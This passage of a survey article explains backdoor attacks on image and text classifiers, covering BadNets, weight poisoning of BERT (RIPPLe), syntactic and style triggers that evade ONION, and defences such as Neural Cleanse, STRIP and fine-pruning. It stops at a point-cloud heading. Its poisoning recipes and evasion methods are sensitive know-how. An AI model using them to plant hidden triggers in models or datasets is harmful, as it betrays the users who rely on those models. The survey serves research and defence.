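# Backdoor attacks beyond image classification: text, point clouds, segmentation, and image compression and restoration

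## How backdoors were first planted in image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as expected on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, but the attacker who planted it can set it off at will. Some researchers call backdoors trojans and the affected models trojaned. Researchers first developed the attack in 2017 on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. They have since extended it to text models, classifiers of 3D shapes, networks that label every pixel of a scene, and networks that output images.

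Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing time, so many users outsource training to a cloud provider, download a network that somebody else has trained, or gather training images from sources they cannot check. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could exploit this reliance to plant a backdoor in the network.

### The BadNets recipe

The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger, such as a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner. He copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, and changes its label to the target. He then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network in the usual way. The network learns from the ordinary images what each class looks like, and from the stamped copies that the trigger predicts the target label whatever else the image shows.

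An attacker could more simply add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the normal answer. Gu and colleagues considered this design but set it aside because the user usually specifies the architecture and would notice an extra part. The attacker therefore has to get the same effect from the weights alone (the numbers that training adjusts), and training on images stamped with the trigger is one way to find such weights.

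Write f for the backdoored model, x for an ordinary input with correct label y, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the target label. The attacker wants two things at once:

f(x) = y for ordinary inputs x

f(T(x)) = t for inputs whose correct label is not t

In *BadNets*, the first goal is met when accuracy on the user's own held-out images reaches the threshold at which the user accepts the model. The second goal is looser than the formula above because it requires only that the output differ from an honestly trained model's, so it also covers untargeted attacks, in which the attacker just wants the model to be wrong.

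The attack worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues trained networks to misread one digit as another when the image contained a single bright pixel, and tried all 90 combinations. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the pixel. The researchers then attacked a detector for American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker's design, the network read between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs went from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%. But with one of the three stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. The network also classified a real stop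 sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When a user adapted the backdoored American network to Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A Swedish network built from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone explains only a small part of the drop.

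### Counting success

Nearly every backdoor study reports clean performance and the attack success rate (ASR). Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does its normal job on inputs without the trigger. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the output the attacker wants.

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 images of digits, 1,000 of each, and the attacker's target is 7. A poisoning rate of 1% means that he alters 100 images. He picks 100 that do not show a 7, stamps them and relabels them as 7. The training set now has 1,100 images with the label 7, and one in eleven of them is a fake. (Here he alters images in place; in *BadNets* he adds stamped copies, which changes the arithmetic slightly.)

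After training, a tester runs the model on 2,000 new images, 200 of each digit. Without the trigger, the model labels 1,960 correctly, so its clean performance is 98%. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester sets aside the 200 real sevens, adds the trigger to the other 1,800 images and counts how many the model labels 7. If it labels 1,746 of them 7, the ASR is 1,746 / 1,800 = 97%. The real sevens are excluded because even a model without a backdoor would label them 7, which would give it an ASR of about 10%.

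Even with that precaution, a clean model's ASR is not always zero. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added a trigger to test images and ran them through a network trained without poisoned examples. In one set-up, with "cat" as the target class, the network classified 8% of these images as cats. An ASR is therefore most informative when reported alongside the rate for a clean model.

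### What the attacker controls

Studies of backdoors differ most in how much power they give the attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker only alters training examples, and the victim trains the model. In model modification, the attacker trains the network or edits its weights, then distributes the result. *BadNets* poisons a training set, but it counts as model modification here because its attacker also runs the training, may adjust the learning settings until the backdoor works, may set weights by hand, and delivers a finished model.

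Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a weaker attacker, who knows neither the architecture of the victim's model nor its training data and can only add a few examples to that data, as an insider on a data-collection team might. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images, or roughly one in ten thousand, were enough for an ASR above 90%. Five were enough when the backdoor only had to respond to slight variations of one particular photograph. The lowest share that Gu and colleagues reported as sufficient on digits was 10%, so the weaker attacker needed far less poisoned data than the first experiments suggested.

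*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker has a trained model but not its original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible, then retrains the model slightly to link those neurons to the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeds 98%.

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, and a person looking through the data might notice a stamped 3 labelled as a 7. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so every altered example looks correctly labelled. This makes the backdoor harder to train, because the network can recognise a 7 from its ordinary features without relying on the stamp. Attackers therefore often have to distort the images to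 make those features harder to use.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that make an unmodified model err. The dependable test is whether somebody tampered with the model or its training data. Wang and colleagues make this distinction, and Gu and colleagues put it in terms of software, where adversarial examples exploit bugs in a non-malicious model and a backdoor is something an attacker installed. Wang and colleagues also say that an adversarial change works on only one image, while a trigger works on almost any image. This second distinction does not hold in general, because a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single added pattern found by optimisation, shifts an unmodified model's output on most inputs and so behaves much like a trigger from the outside.

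### Kinds of trigger

A patch trigger replaces a small block of pixels, like the square or the Post-it note. A blended trigger lays a whole picture faintly over the input. Chen and colleagues computed α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the input, k is the attacker's picture (they used Hello Kitty and random noise), and α sets how strongly that picture shows. A warp trigger bends the image slightly, which moves pixels without adding a foreign pattern. A frequency trigger strengthens or weakens particular wave patterns in the image, fine or coarse, usually through the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT, which JPEG also uses, writes a block of pixels as a sum of such patterns.

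The trigger can be fainter in the training data than in the attack itself. Chen and colleagues blended sunglasses into the poisoned photographs at α = 0.2, faint enough that a person would struggle to see them, and then had the attacker appear in fully opaque ones. The ASR was still above 90% with 57 poisoned images. The faint trigger helps the attacker because someone might inspect the training data, while only a machine sees the images used in the attack.

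### Four early defences

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut to one label. Making a classifier label images of every other class as, say, "stop sign" normally takes a substantial change to the images, but if a backdoor targets that label, a change the size of the trigger is enough. For each label, the defender computes the smallest patch that sends nearly all clean images to that label, measuring size by the L1 norm of the patch's mask (the sum of its entries, each between 0 and 1). A label whose patch is abnormally small is the likely target. Wang and colleagues scored abnormality by distance from the median and flagged scores above 2. All six of their infected models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2, though in a face model with 1,283 labels the method also flagged 23 labels that were not targets. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*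 (2020) notes that the method works less well as triggers grow. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that methods of this type miss triggers such as a change of image style, which have no fixed pattern to recover.

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends each incoming image with many others and compares the model's predictions. The predictions vary for a clean picture of an 8 blended with other digits, but they stay on the target label if the picture carries a trigger. STRIP therefore flags inputs whose predictions have low entropy, meaning little randomness. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) set the threshold so that 1% of clean inputs would raise a false alarm. They reported that under 1% of triggered inputs went undetected overall, although 1.85% did with a small square on digits. The method also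 detected large triggers, but it had difficulty with triggers that work on only some classes. In one model they built, the trigger turned seven classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They acknowledged that neither STRIP nor Neural Cleanse appears able to detect such a backdoor unless the defender already has some triggered inputs.

Spectral signatures are traces that poisoned examples leave inside the network. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, takes all examples with the same label, and records each one's representation, the list of activations in a late layer. Poisoned examples share one strong feature, the trigger, so their representations tend to be shifted away from the rest. The defender finds the direction in which the representations vary most, scores each example by its squared distance from the mean along that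 direction, deletes the highest scorers and retrains from scratch. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups can be separated when the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share, so rarer poison requires a wider gap. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, the procedure in one run found all 250 poisoned images and reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 1.0%. In the least successful run it missed 57 of the 250, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation on raw pixels failed. The method requires the training data, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a model. Researchers still build on it. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

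Fine-pruning removes the backdoor without first finding it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observed that triggers often activate neurons that are dormant on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to drop, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Pruning alone fails if the attacker puts the backdoor in the same neurons that classify clean images, and brief retraining alone leaves dormant neurons unchanged because clean data never activates them. Together, the two steps cut the ASR from 100% to 0% on faces and from 77% to 2% on spoken digits. On traffic signs the ASR fell only from 99% to 29%, but that attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on their own traffic-sign model, its normal accuracy dropped rapidly.

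Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures all depend on a list of class labels, which a network that outputs an image does not have.

### Measuring images

A classifier's clean performance is the percentage of answers it gets right. Compressing or denoising a photograph has no single right answer, so researchers measure how close the network's output is to a reference image. They use the same measures to judge how visible a trigger is.

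Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and a higher PSNR means closer images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.000025 gives 1 / 0.000025 = 40,000, whose base-10 logarithm is about 4.602, so the PSNR is about 46 dB. The typical error is the square root of the MSE, 0.005, which is a little over one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and which few people could see.

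PSNR does not depend on where the errors are in an image. If a 4 × 4 block in a 256 × 256 greyscale image flips from black to white, the MSE is 16 / 65,536 and the PSNR is still about 36 dB, although the block is easy to see. The structural similarity index (SSIM) partly corrects this. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images window by window and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, with weights fitted to human judgements of likeness. A lower LPIPS score means closer images, and 0 means no measured difference.

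Compression also needs a measure of size, bits per pixel (bpp), which is the length of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of pixels. A 768 × 512 image has 393,216 pixels, so a compressed file of 24,576 bytes (196,608 bits) is 0.5 bpp. The uncompressed original, with 8 bits for each of three colours, is 24 bpp.

Whether a high PSNR in a backdoor study favors the attacker depends on which images it compares. The attacker wants a high PSNR between the clean and triggered inputs, because then the trigger is hard to see. If the attack aims to ruin the output, the attacker also wants a low PSNR between the model's output for the triggered input and the correct output.

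### What each new domain has to redefine

The BadNets recipe assumes that a model takes in a grid of pixels and returns a single label, and outside image classification at least one of these assumptions fails. Sentences and 3D point clouds have no pixels on which to stamp a square, so the attacker needs some other change that the model can pick up and a person will overlook. When the output is not a single label, the attacker also needs a different kind of target from "always answer 7". If a network labels every pixel of a street scene, the attacker might want to erase one pedestrian and leave the rest of the street unchanged. If it returns a photograph, the attacker has to specify which wrong photograph it should return or how bad the output should be. A label either matches the target or doesn't, but an output image can be somewhat blurred or slightly off, so someone has to decide how much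 damage counts as a success before a success rate can be reported.

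## Text classifiers: from rare words to natural sentences, 2019 to 2023

A text classifier, like an image classifier, assigns its input one label from a fixed list, so the BadNets method works on it almost unchanged. Companies use text classifiers to filter spam, flag abusive posts and detect fraud, and an attacker who can force the label "not spam" can get spam past the filter. The hard part is designing the trigger, and much of the work between 2019 and 2023 went into finding one that neither a reader nor a simple program would notice.

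### Why text is harder than pixels

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone seeing the difference, but words are discrete. Adding 0.5 to the word "movie" means nothing, as Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) remarked in *BadNL*. The attacker has to insert, delete or replace whole characters or words, and a reader can usually see the change. A tiny edit may also reverse the meaning of a sentence. For example, adding one letter to "not" makes it "knot" and removes a negation. A trigger is also harder to place in a sentence than in a photograph, where a square in the corner leaves the object in the middle intact. No part of a sentence is reliably unimportant, and language models are sensitive to word order.

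Some visible changes to a text make no difference to the model. A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Some models replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so two different misspellings become the same input. Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, therefore advised attackers who do not know how the victim's model splits text to use real words instead of typing errors.

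Two kinds of network appear throughout this research. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of what it has read. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes the whole passage at once. Google trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, and users then adapt it to their own task.

### Inserted words and sentences

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) was the first backdoor study devoted to text. Dai and Chen attacked a sentiment classifier, which they trained on 10,000 IMDB film reviews to label each review as positive or negative. Their trigger was a neutral sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", which they inserted into negative reviews that they relabelled as positive. They placed it at random positions in the training reviews, even inside other sentences, so that the model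 would respond to it anywhere. When attacking the trained model, the attacker could then put the sentence wherever it read naturally.

With 100 poisoned reviews, a poisoning rate of 1%, the five-word trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.0%, and a fifteen-word version had 95.5%. At 2%, all three trigger lengths tested had an ASR above 96%, and at higher rates length made almost no difference. Clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for a model without the backdoor.

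In BadNL, Chen and colleagues compared character, word and sentence triggers. They attacked LSTMs trained on IMDB and Amazon reviews, and a BERT model trained on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on five levels from very negative to very positive. The basic character trigger edits one word, for instance changing "ideas" to "ideal". A subtler version inserts zero-width characters, so the reader still sees "ideas" but the model receives the token for an unknown word. Placed at the end of the text, this invisible trigger had an ASR of 99.9% on IMDB, 99.3% on Amazon and 100% on SST-5. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on IMDB and Amazon and rose by 1.5 points on SST-5. A program that strips non-printing characters before classification would remove the trigger.

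The basic word trigger is a fixed word such as "first", and the basic sentence trigger is a fixed sentence such as "practice makes perfect". For most of their results, the researchers added a poisoned copy of every training sentence, so half of the final training data was poisoned. This is far more than an outsider could probably add to someone else's dataset. They then looked for the lowest rate that still gave an ASR of at least 90% on SST-5, and found that they needed poisoned copies equal to 2% of the original training set for the basic triggers and 3% for the invisible characters.

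Sun objected that such triggers look wrong. He ran a grammar checker over texts containing nonsense strings such as "cf" and "bb", which other researchers had used as triggers, and it flagged almost all of them. He instead proposed the exclamations "wow!", "oh my god!" and "kidding me!". On SST-2, the two-label version of the same film sentences, these had an ASR of 100% against BERT, and clean accuracy fell from 92.85% to 92.02%. Word-level triggers also had an ASR of 100%, with clean accuracy of 91.96%, while character-level triggers had an ASR of 92.13% and clean accuracy of 91.92%. Sun gives no poisoning rate and reports no test with human readers, so the claim that people would overlook these triggers rests on the triggers being ordinary English.

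### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

By 2020 many developers built text classifiers by downloading a pretrained model such as BERT and fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller labelled dataset of their own). In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether a backdoor in the downloaded weights could survive fine-tuning. This is a harder form of model modification, because the victim continues training the model after the attacker has released it.

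Write θ for the model's weights. The poisoning loss L_P(θ) is low when the model gives the target label to triggered text, and the fine-tuning loss L_FT(θ) is low when it does the victim's task well. The attacker wants weights θ_P for which the poisoning loss is low after the victim has fine-tuned them:

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

Solving this directly is hard, because the attacker would have to work through the whole fine-tuning process to judge each candidate set of weights. Kurita and colleagues looked at a single fine-tuning step instead. A step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_FT(θ), where the gradient ∇L_FT points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the poisoning loss then changes by

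−η ∇L_P(θ)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ)

The product of the two gradients is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and in that case the victim's step raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor. If the product is −3 and η is 0.01, for example, the poisoning loss goes up by 0.03. The researchers therefore trained the poisoned weights to minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term is zero when the gradients agree and grows as they conflict, and λ scales it. The method is called RIPPLe, for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning. An attacker who does not have the victim's data can calculate the fine-tuning loss on a similar public dataset. The penalty is based on the direction of one step from the starting weights, so it makes the backdoor more likely to survive fine-tuning but does not guarantee that it will survive a long training run.

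A second technique, embedding surgery, takes advantage of rare words. The triggers "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" seldom appear in the victim's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings. Before running RIPPLe, the attacker trains a simple classifier on word counts and picks the ten words most strongly tied to the target label, with a preference for frequent ones. For positive sentiment, these would be words like "great" and "amazing". The attacker then takes their embeddings from a model fine-tuned on clean data and replaces each trigger's embedding with their average, so a string such as "cf" starts out with a positive association. The combination of embedding surgery and RIPPLe is called RIPPLES.

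The results below are for BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, first with standard settings and then with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. "Plain poisoning" means minimising L_P alone. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Attacker's data | Method | Standard fine-tuning | More aggressive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Clean model | 4.2 / 92.9 | 6.3 / 90.9 |
| Victim's own dataset | Plain poisoning | 100 / 91.5 | 39.5 / 89.5 |
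| Victim's own dataset | RIPPLe | 100 / 93.1 | 50.5 / 90.2 |
| Victim's own dataset | RIPPLES | 100 / 92.3 | 63.1 / 90.7 |
| IMDB reviews | Plain poisoning | 14.5 / 83.1 | 10.3 / 76.6 |
| IMDB reviews | RIPPLe | 99.8 / 92.7 | 29.6 / 89.8 |
| IMDB reviews | RIPPLES | 100 / 92.2 | 52.8 / 90.1 |

Half the examples in the attacker's poisoning set carried a trigger, which is practical when the attacker does the training. With standard settings, plain poisoning often matched the ASR of the more elaborate methods, and both reached 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews in place of the victim's data. The elaborate methods were needed with the IMDB data and under aggressive fine-tuning. The aggressive settings reduced the ASR considerably, but they also lowered accuracy by two points for an honest user, and RIPPLES still succeeded at least half the time. Neither of its components achieved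 this alone. With the victim's own data, embedding surgery reached 38.6% under those settings, and surgery with plain poisoning reached 50.7%.

The attack was less effective on spam. On the Enron collection of emails, RIPPLES caused only 57.8% of spam to be classified as "not spam", even with thirty trigger words in each email. The clean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.8, compared with 99.0 without the attack. Plain poisoning reached 97.1% but cut the F1 score to 41.0, too low for anyone to keep using the model. Kurita and colleagues suspected that the get-rich-quick schemes and drug offers in these emails were too strong a signal for the trigger to override.

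Triggers can also be meaningful words. The same researchers used the names of five companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, to make a classifier label any review positive. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 92%. Somebody with a commercial interest could use such a backdoor without altering the victim's inputs, since other people would type the trigger.

One proposed check on downloaded weights is to add each word in the vocabulary in turn to sample texts and record how often it changes the label. Rare words that change it unusually often are suspect. The five triggers stood out clearly for sentiment and abusive language, but less so for spam, where the attack itself was weaker. Testing single words would also struggle to find a trigger that needs several words together. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) uses such combined triggers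 and puts the backdoor in the first layers of the network, on the grounds that fine-tuning washes out changes in the higher layers.

### ONION: deleting the word that does not fit

Chen and Dai (2020), who had also built the LSTM attack, introduced one of the first defences for text in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. Their method examines how words change the LSTM's internal state, uses this to find likely trigger words, and removes the training examples that contain them. Like spectral signatures, it needs the training data.

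Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, cleaned the input instead. An inserted word such as "cf" has nothing to do with its surroundings, and a language model can detect this. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text: fluent, ordinary writing has low perplexity, and writing full of surprises has high perplexity. ONION calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole input with GPT-2, then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

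fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A large positive score means the text reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender uses clean examples to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

In an invented example, the input is "the film was cf slow and dull", the threshold is 100, and GPT-2 gives the whole sentence a perplexity of 600.

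| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| film | 680 | −80 |
| cf | 110 | 490 |
| slow | 560 | 40 |

If the four words not shown also score below 100, ONION deletes only the trigger, "cf", and the classifier receives "the film was slow and dull". The backdoor is still in the weights, but it does not activate without the trigger.

Across five attacks, three datasets and two kinds of network, ONION lowered the ASR by up to 56 points on average, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. On SST-2 with BERT, the ASR of rare-word triggers fell from 100% to 38.1%. ONION deleted the trigger in 690 of the 912 test sentences, and the attack succeeded in all 222 where it missed. An inserted sentence was harder to remove from the same dataset, and its ASR fell only to 75.6%, probably because deleting one word of "I watched this movie" does little to improve fluency.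 On news articles, however, the ASR of the sentence trigger fell to 36.6% and that of the rare words only to 52.3%. The attacker had put five rare words into each article, and one that escapes deletion may be enough to trigger the backdoor.

ONION also deletes harmless words. In a review about an actor's move from television to cinema, it removed the trigger "mn" and the word "screen". Such deletions rarely changed the classifier's prediction, and about 71% of clean sentences lost no words. Length is a more serious problem, because GPT-2 has to process the text again for every word in it. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed against attacks on long IMDB reviews. Its own method scores words by their contribution to the classifier's decision and ran about three times faster than ONION.

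### Triggers without an odd word

ONION and the earlier keyword method look for particular words, so an attacker could avoid both by making the trigger a property of the whole sentence. BadNL already included several such attacks, one of which changed the main verb to a rare tense, the future perfect continuous, so that "manages to be original" became "will have been managing to be original". Its ASR was 97.3% on Amazon reviews and close to 100% on IMDB and SST-5, and accuracy fell by less than two points. On SST-5, poisoned copies amounting to 4% of the training set were enough.

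*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentence structure as the trigger. The researchers took twenty common sentence patterns that a paraphrasing network had learned to produce and chose the one that was rarest in the victim's training set. For all three of their datasets, this was a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The network then rewrote a random share of the training examples in this pattern, turning, for example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The researchers discarded paraphrases that repeated words or had very high perplexity, gave the rest the target label, and trained the model as usual. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker runs the input text through the same paraphrasing network.

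They tested LSTM and BERT classifiers on film sentiment (SST-2), offensive language (OLID) and news topics (AG's News). Every ASR was above 90%, and some reached 100%. The poisoning rates were high, at 20% in most settings and 30% when BERT was later fine-tuned on clean data. For SST-2, 20% means rewriting nearly 1,400 of the 6,920 training sentences. They chose the rate that gave the highest ASR while losing less than two points of clean accuracy, so the results don't show how little poison would have been enough. Still, 1,400 sentences is far more than the hundred reviews that Dai and Chen needed.

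ONION is poorly suited to removing this kind of trigger. Suppose the attacker rewrites the invented review as "when you watch the film, it is slow and dull". If the sentence has a perplexity of 70 and deleting any one word changes that by at most 20, every score is well below the threshold of 100. ONION therefore deletes nothing, and the trigger, which is the arrangement of the clauses, reaches the classifier unchanged. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues report that their attack kept an ASR above 90% under a defence that cut the ASR of inserted triggers to about 50%.

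Writing style can also serve as a trigger, and like syntax, it can't be identified from any single word. In the StyleBkd attack, a style-transfer model rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry while trying to keep its content. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), StyleBkd has an ASR above 90% and strongly resists ONION.

A third approach replaces words with others of similar meaning. BadNL's thesaurus trigger swaps one word for the rarest of its near neighbours, for example "ideas" for "concepts". Placed at the end of the text, this trigger had an ASR of 96.7% on IMDB, 93.3% on Amazon and 90.0% on SST-5. A related trigger blends word embeddings, much as the attacks in the previous section blend images. A language model first proposes a word that suits the context, with embedding e₁. The attacker then combines it with the embedding e₂ of a secret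 trigger word, as λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂, and inserts a real word whose embedding is close to the result. At λ = 0.5, the ASR on IMDB was about 96%. At λ = 1, where the secret word has no influence on the choice, the ASR dropped to 50.3%, so a word that only fits the context does not work as a trigger.

In these attacks the researchers wrote the substitution rule by hand, but the LWS attack learns it. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes a component of LWS, called a trigger inserter, that substitutes synonyms so that they reliably activate the backdoor. The attacker therefore does not need one telltale word that appears in every poisoned text.

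Triggers based on syntax or style are better concealed than single words, but *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* argues that they are less effective. The poisoning rates may explain why *Hidden Killer* still reports success rates near 100%. A classifier can learn what "cf" means from a few examples, while an abstract pattern like clause order varies from sentence to sentence and probably requires more examples. In BadNL, too, the basic triggers needed a poisoning rate of 2% on SST-5, and the context-dependent words needed 6%.

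Textual backdoor attacks of the time did poorly in some difficult situations, and Yangyi Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed two remedies in *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*. The first is to train the model on an extra task, telling poisoned texts from clean ones, which requires the attacker to control the training. The second is to keep the original of each poisoned text in the dataset, whereas *Hidden Killer* had replaced the originals with their paraphrases. The model then sees nearly the same content under two labels, and the trigger is the most useful way to tell them apart.

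### Disputes over measurement

If the trigger is ordinary language, such as "wow!" in a film review, innocent users will sometimes set off the backdoor, and enough odd results might lead the operator to discover it. Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings partly for this reason, since a trigger like "the" would appear in unrelated text and make the backdoor easy to detect.

A trigger that is common enough in ordinary text also lowers clean accuracy. In the ONION experiments, an LSTM without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 79.0% on SST-2. With rare-word triggers, clean accuracy was 76.9% and the ASR was 94.1%. With high-frequency words, clean accuracy fell to 70.9% and the ASR to 58.3%. BadNL reports the same effect with the present perfect as the trigger. The ASR and clean accuracy each dropped by roughly 10% on IMDB, where 44% of reviews contain that tense, but the ASR fell by only 0.5%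 on SST-5, where 5.3% of the texts contain it.

Accuracy is a much weaker check for false activation when the trigger is an uncommon phrase. If one review in a thousand contains the trigger, false activation can lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a tester to notice. A better test would take untriggered texts that resemble the trigger and count how many receive the target label. Sun did not do this for "wow!", and Dai and Chen did not test reviews that contained only part of their trigger sentence. The syntactic trigger has the same weakness. Its pattern was the rarest of twenty common ones, but it still appears in ordinary sentences such as "when the film ended, I was asleep."

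The second dispute is over whether the trigger changes the meaning of the text. The tester inserts a trigger into a negative review and counts the attack as successful if the model answers "positive". That is fair only if the review is still negative. A paraphrase can soften a criticism or lose a negation, so "positive" may be the correct label, whereas a patch in the corner of a photograph does not turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. Testing a clean model on the same altered texts provides a baseline. Kurita and colleagues did this for their inserted strings, and clean models flipped between 0.4% and 13.9% of labels, depending on the task and the training settings. The baseline matters more for paraphrases because they change far more of the text.

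BadNL measured similarity of meaning in two ways. All its triggers scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure based on BERT, which runs from 0 to 1. Ten paid annotators also judged 700 pairs of texts, giving 2 for the same meaning, 1 for an acceptable change and 0 for a significant one. The subtler triggers scored higher than the basic ones by 82% for characters, 216% for words and 167% for sentences. These gains are relative, so the scores themselves may still be low. The automatic measure ranked character triggers last, but the annotators rated the invisible characters best, since they could see no difference. A similarity score from a model is therefore weak evidence of what a reader would notice.

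Basic numbers are hard to compare across papers. Dai and Chen's 1% poisoning rate means a hundred reviews out of ten thousand, while BadNL's "100%" means that half the final dataset is poisoned. Some studies insert one trigger word per text and others thirty. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), a paper on defences, cites two attempts to improve how text attacks are evaluated. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021) reconsiders what it takes for a text attack to go unnoticed. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* introduced OpenBackdoor, a framework and benchmark for running text attacks and defences under the same conditions, which makes their figures comparable. Someone still has to judge whether an altered review keeps its original meaning.

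### Defences against natural triggers, 2021 to 2026

Since a natural trigger contains no odd word, several defences disturb the text and watch how the model reacts, as STRIP does by blending images. The BadNL researchers sketched mutation testing, in which the defender alters the input in many random ways and suspects a trigger if the predictions barely change. *RAP* (2021) applies a similar idea with one added word. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the defender constructs a perturbation that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but barely affects triggered ones, then flags the inputs whose confidence hardly moves. That paper's own tests used "cf" as the defender's word, the same string Kurita and colleagues had used in their attack.

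A defender could also rewrite every input, for example into a common sentence pattern, to destroy the structure that carries a syntactic trigger. But this would also rewrite clean texts, which might lose some of their meaning. An attacker can also use more than one pattern at once. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines the sentence pattern from *Hidden Killer* with the subjunctive mood. This gives the model a second signal to learn and is meant to make the attack harder to notice and more effective.

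Work on repairing the model itself has continued. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* tries removing parts of the network, as fine-pruning did for images, and tests this against the syntactic and style attacks. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tries to make a backdoored model stop responding to the trigger. It is tested on three kinds of trigger: inserted rare words, an appended fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* sentence pattern. The triggers appear in 10% of the training examples from outside the target class. All three designs were in use by 2021, and success against them would be weak evidence that the method works on triggers that combine several patterns or adapt to each text. The tests also don't cover models that output text instead of a label, although BadNL had already shown that a backdoor can make a translation model add a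 phrase of the attacker's choosing.

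## Point-cloud classifiers: triggers made of shape and position, 2021 to 2026

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce point clouds, and self-driving cars and robots use them to recognise the objects around them. A point-cloud classifier takes the points that belong to one object and labels it, for example, as "chair" or "pedestrian". As with photographs and film reviews, the attacker wants a wrong label of his choice, but here he has to build the trigger out of shape and position.

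### How a few points can decide the label

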